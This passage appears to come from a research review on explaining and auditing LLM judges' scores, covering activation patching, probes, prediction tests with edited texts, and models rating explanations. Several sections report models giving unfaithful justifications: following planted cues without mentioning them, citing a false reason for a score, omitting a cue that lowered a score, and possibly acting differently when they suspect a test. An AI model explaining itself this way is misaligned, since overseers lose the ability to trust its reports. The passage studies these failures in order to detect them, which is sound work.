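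The shared part might represent a low score. The researchers chose cases in which the score had fallen, so their directions could capture that fall as well as the judge's response to the cue. An evaluator who wants to correct a bias this way should also test the correction on answers that deserve a low score. If their scores rise too, the correction is making the judge more lenient rather than less biased. Xu and colleagues say only that the direction is sufficient to move the score, not that the judge normally uses it to reach a score.

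They also used the directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. On three benchmarks that they hadn't used in training, the predictor ranked a randomly chosen lowered score as riskier than a randomly chosen fair one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text and wasn't trained for the task did so 63% of the time. But the cues were of the same seven kinds as in training, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect an unfamiliar kind. For a known cue, removing it and running the judge again is simpler and shows its effect on that score.

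### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge's internal activations can contain useful information that is missing from its verdict. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers with YES or NO. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the outputs of 32 attention heads at the point where the verdict begins, to predict whether each answer was correct. They compared the probe with the probability of YES, rescaled so that the probabilities of YES and NO summed to one.

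The comparison assumed that people could review only 5% of the answers. In all six combinations of model and dataset, reviewing the answers that the probe ranked lowest caught more errors than using the judge's own score, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the probe's ranking caught 49% of the errors and the judge's score caught 26%. With about 80 errors among 1,319 answers, that is roughly 39 errors instead of 21.

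Gulati and Wunder also used the probe to choose which problems the model should solve again with five new attempts and a majority vote. Choosing 10% of the problems this way raised accuracy by 2.20 percentage points more than choosing them at random for Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.89 points more for Gemma 3 12B. Much of this benefit was available without looking inside the model, since a detector that used only seven surface features of each solution, such as its length and number of digits, gained 1.21 points for Llama and 0.59 for Gemma.

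The probe also transferred badly between the two mathematics datasets. Training it on one and testing it on the other made its ranking worse in all six cases, and the judge's own score did better than the transferred probe in five. The experiments changed the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum length of its answers along with the dataset, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

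Gulati and Wunder point out that the probe may not detect correctness itself. The judge usually believes that correct answers are correct, so the training labels can't distinguish correctness from the judge's belief. The probe also shows only that the heads contain information related to correctness, not that the judge used it in its verdict. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would have to intervene by changing that information and see whether the verdict changed.

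### What interventions add to highlights and justifications

Activation patching measures an effect on the score and its direction, which a highlight made from attention weights does not. It also doesn't depend on the judge's written justifications, so it can reveal the influence of a label that none of them mention.

Tracing by intervention could be especially useful for judges that write reasons before their score. The previous section edited a wrong date in the text and the judge's written comment about it separately, to distinguish their effects. With access to the weights, an evaluator could restore clean values only at the summary's tokens or only at the justification's tokens, without changing any words. None of these five studies tried this.

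The results are hard to use as reasons, though. It doesn't help a student who disputes a grade to hear that attention in layer 14 restored 67% of the difference. The student could understand "the date was wrong", but the researchers in these experiments already knew that because they had planted the error. Patching then shows how the error's effect reached the score. When nobody knows what lowered the score, patching doesn't produce a list of the text's faults. Someone still has to suggest a possible cause and write a version of the text without it.

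Most people who use a hosted judge can't run these tests, and results from an open model would explain only that model's score. The five studies also measured or changed internal values only in small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and none traced a score through a long written justification. Even at this scale, the tests take considerable computing. Vasava and Jiang used about 800 GPU-hours on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and spent half of that time switching off heads one at a time.

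## Testing an explanation by predicting new scores, and why another model's rating of it is not enough

An explanation that helps a reader understand why a judge gave a score should also help them predict how the judge's score will change when the text changes. Researchers call this property simulatability. Testing it doesn't require the judge's weights, and the same test works for highlights, counterfactual edits and written justifications, because it measures only how well the explanation helps a reader predict scores.

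### The prediction test

For a judge that rates single texts, the test works as follows:

1. Take a text that the judge has scored and write several edited versions of it.
2. Run the judge on each edited version and record the new scores.
3. Show a reader the original text, its score and an edited version, and ask for a prediction of the new score.
4. Show another reader the same material together with the explanation, and ask for the same prediction.
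5. Repeat this for many texts and compare the two readers' accuracy.

The readers can be people or language models. The same model can predict both with and without the explanation, in either order, because no information carries over between runs, whereas a person has to predict without the explanation first. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instructed its human readers to follow the explanation wherever it applied to the new input and to use ordinary knowledge for the rest.

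Suppose a judge rates 100 news summaries, each with a factual error and a label saying that an expert wrote it. (The numbers here are invented.) The evaluator makes two edited versions of each summary, one with the error corrected and one with the label removed. Readers predict whether each edit will change the expected rating by at least 0.25. The judge's justifications always mention the error and never the label, so a reader who follows them predicts a change after every correction and no change after every label removal.

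| Edit | Ratings that moved | Correct predictions without the justification | Correct predictions with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 80 of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Label removed | 60 of 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Both | 140 of 200 | 110 (55%) | 120 (60%) |

The justifications raise accuracy by 5 percentage points. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

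normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The normalised gain here is 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11, so the justifications remove 11% of the reader's errors. The choice of edits can change the result. With only edits that corrected errors, the normalised gain would be 0.50, but with only edits that removed labels, the justifications would have made the reader's predictions worse. It also helps to report the accuracy of a constant guess, because predicting a change every time would be right 70% of the time here, more often than either reader.

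### People gained confidence but little accuracy

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* included a judging task, in which a model chose the better of two responses and explained its choice. The other prediction studies described here used tasks other than judging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Readers saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to an altered version.

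With GPT-4's explanations, 28 volunteers' accuracy at predicting the model's answers rose only from 61% to 63%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of that increase may come from looking at the same question twice, but a reader who feels much surer and is barely more accurate is in a worse position to question a score. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

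Language models gained far more from explanations than people did. The weaker of two model readers improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. Some of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to guess. On one type of question, the weaker reader scored 40.5% without an explanation, below the 50% that random answers would get, probably because declining to guess counts as wrong. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a model reader is therefore weak evidence of how much a person would learn from the same explanation.

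### Readers that solve the task themselves

A reader's predictions may also improve because the explanation contains useful facts about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, with the range across the three models.

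| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rephrased fluently by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The sentences and words came from a method that alters the input and measures the effect on the answer. Isolated words were nearly useless, which is a problem for any word-level highlights. The advantage of reasoning written before the answer did not extend to StrategyQA, where it was no better than justifications written afterwards.

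Hong and Roth also gave the reader one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers. So about three quarters of the gain had little to do with how Llama itself reached its answers. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which helped the reader predict that the model would decline to say when the office was founded.

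Sometimes a reader hardly needs the explanation to predict a model's output. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used models as readers to predict the output of text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, and a reader that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, readers scored above 70% with only a task description and the names of the categories, and explanations added little. The readers had evidently solved the task themselves and also made some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

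Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a different problem, because the best explanation was then one that only revealed which category each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately uninformative explanation like this as a baseline, and testing many cases where the model is wrong. A model reader could predict a judge's score by rating the edited text itself, so the most informative cases are those where the judge's score differs from the one the reader would have given.

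The opposite failure occurs when a reader can't set its own preferences aside. Urban's (2026) University of Vienna master's thesis, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, used a small judge model as the reader. The judge received a news article and five summaries, and had to pick the one written by DistilBART, an older summarising model. Its prompt contained examples of DistilBART's summaries, with or without the sentences or phrases that had most influenced each one.

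Without these highlights, the reader was right 6.4% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. The best version of the highlights raised this to 8.6%, which is within the variation between runs. On a second set of articles, highlighted phrases lowered accuracy from 6.2% to about 4%. The reader nearly always chose a more fluent summary by Llama 3. In one case it correctly described DistilBART's plain, concise style but attributed it to the Llama summary. Urban's results show a judge model failing as a reader, but they can't show whether the highlights were faithful, because a reader that doesn't follow the task will fail with any explanation.

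### Generating the edits automatically

The prediction test is laborious because it needs many varied edits. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe CHIVE, a system that finds surprising behaviour in a model and investigates it with edited prompts. One model collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, and another searches the responses for odd behaviour and tests 5 to 15 edits that might explain it.

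In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2. An evaluator could investigate an unexpectedly low score from a judge in the same way, although Karvonen and colleagues did not study judges.

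They used the results to test tools that translate a model's internal values into words or lists of concepts. A reader model was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Three such tools gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Their output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output included that connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Attention highlights similarly mark a word without showing what it did to the score. The test excluded activation patching, because changing the model's internal values would come close to running the experiment that the reader was supposed to predict.

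### Training a model to be predictable

Prediction can be used to train models as well as to measure their explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for written reasoning that let a reader model predict their answers to altered questions. Many of the questions contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the reader had to predict the model's answer with the cue removed. As a baseline, another reader saw only the model's answer, without its reasoning.

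On one set of logic problems, training raised the share of influential cues that the reader detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model produced much of the training text by rewriting its own reasoning to mention the cue's influence. The trained models could still follow the cues, but their reasoning mentioned this more often.

The improvement was much narrower than it appears from these figures. Prediction on more general changes to the questions improved by only about 2 percentage points, and on two of four datasets this was because the answers became easier to predict without any reasoning. Training also transferred poorly to cues against an answer. A combined measure of detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A judge trained this way might report that an expert label raised a score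 but omit a note that lowered one. Readers who had seen it report the first kind of cue could then be more easily misled by the omission.

### Is prediction enough?

Some researchers treat successful prediction as evidence that an explanation is faithful, or even as the measure of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores faithfulness by how accurately a model that reads the explanation predicts new behaviour. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should let an observer learn a model's decision criteria. They tested explanations from 18 models on about 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five models as readers. They found that the explanations reduced the readers' prediction errors by up to a third.

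They argue in part that cue tests no longer work on the strongest models because these models have learned to ignore planted hints. That may be true of simple hints, but as described earlier, a note from a supposed expert still changed Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts as a judge.

Hong and Roth, by contrast, don't claim that a helpful explanation describes the model's internal process, and Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" only for a testable claim about behaviour. A false explanation can predict well. Suppose a judge marks summaries down for being long, but its justifications cite irrelevant detail. Long summaries usually contain more irrelevant detail, so a reader who believes the justifications will predict most scores correctly. The explanation fails only on edits that change one property but not the other, such as adding relevant facts.

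Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps readers merely by being informative, by replacing it with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped readers more, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but the model might have learned it in training rather than by observing its own reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of special self-knowledge in a different test, where a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data. Explanations can also fail seriously even when they help on average. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 justified a moral decision by a principle about not causing harm, then abandoned that principle when the genders in the story were swapped.

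For someone disputing a grade, an explanation's ability to predict scores usually matters most, because they need to know how the score would change if the date were right or the label were gone. A false explanation is also less likely to pass when it is tested on a wider range of edits. But when nobody can construct a suitable edit, correct predictions about other edits are only indirect evidence. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested.

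### Asking another model whether the reasons are correct

Many evaluators skip the edits and ask a second model to rate the explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows, for decisions made by fixed rules, that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation mentions only the assets. It is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused again.

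The same can happen with the earlier summary that has both a wrong date and a wrong name. "The date is wrong" is a true reason for its low score, but correcting only the date does not raise the score.

Arunkumar's decisions came from explicit rules, so a program could check exactly whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the refusal. Twenty language models wrote the explanations. Three models then rated a sample of them from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request approved, and overall quality. The last three columns give the probability that an explanation that passed the program's check was rated higher than one that failed, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 0.50.

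| Rater | Reasons rated 4 or 5 for truth | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on them work?" | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The high approval rates are partly reasonable, since most explanations did name a real reason. A rater was right, for example, to call the explanation about the family's assets true. But when raters were asked whether explanations were true, their ratings barely distinguished those that named a real reason from those that didn't, with values of only 0.54 to 0.56.

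The raters gave their overall quality ratings just after considering whether the advice would work, so those ratings aren't the easy alternative they seem to be. When Luna rated quality in a separate call, the value for its quality ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations, while the value for its answers about acting on the advice stayed at about 0.97. A good question also isn't enough if the rater can't work out the answer, as Qwen's 0.67 shows.

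These raters dealt with decisions determined by fixed rules, so a capable model could in principle work out what a change would do. No such rules determine a judge's score, so a model rating the judge's explanation can only estimate how the judge would behave. There is also little evidence that models can replace experts in assessing explanations of less rule-bound decisions. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models assessed passages meant to explain predicted court outcomes. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair, and their assessments of the same document were less consistent than the expert's. The study used only 30 documents, so even that level of agreement is uncertain.

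### Plausible explanations make judges more lenient

Reading the explanation may also affect the rater's judgment. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. In some runs they added an explanation supporting the answer and changed nothing else.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. With an ordinary justification they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. When the added text had the format of an explanation but no content, they accepted only 10%, so most of the effect came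 from the content.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with an ordinary justification compared with 23.3% without one. To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues calculate

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)] and d′ = z(W) − z(R),

where W is the share of wrong answers rejected, R is the share of right answers rejected, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A lower c means a judge accepts answers more readily, and a higher d′ means it separates right from wrong better. Using the average rates above, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ barely moves, from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges had become more lenient, but no worse at distinguishing right from wrong. Overall accuracy hid the change almost completely, falling by less than 2 percentage points.

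Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. Both rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on another dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But telling them to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0.

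These judges rated answers about images, not the faithfulness of explanations. But a model used to rate whether a justification is faithful is in a similar position, because it is given a score and a coherent argument for that score, usually with no independent evidence of what caused it.

### Choosing a question that the judge can answer

For the news summary with the wrong date, the evaluator should ask the rater, "If an editor corrected only the date, would the judge's expected rating rise by at least 0.25?" The answer depends on the judge's behaviour, and the evaluator can check it by running the judge on the corrected summary. A rater asked "Is this justification correct?" might only check the date against the article. The evaluator should also ask how the rating would change if an editor altered something the justification leaves out, such as the author's label, because a rater that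 sees only the stated reasons has no cause to consider it.

Running the edit is better than asking a rater to predict its effect, when practical. If there are too many explanations to test this way, the evaluator can run the edits for a random sample and compare the results with the rater's predictions. Edits that changed the score should be analyzed separately from those that didn't, because a rater that accepts every stated reason will do well only on the first group. The rater should also make predictions without seeing the justification, to show whether reading it makes the predictions more accurate or just makes the rater more likely to agree with it.
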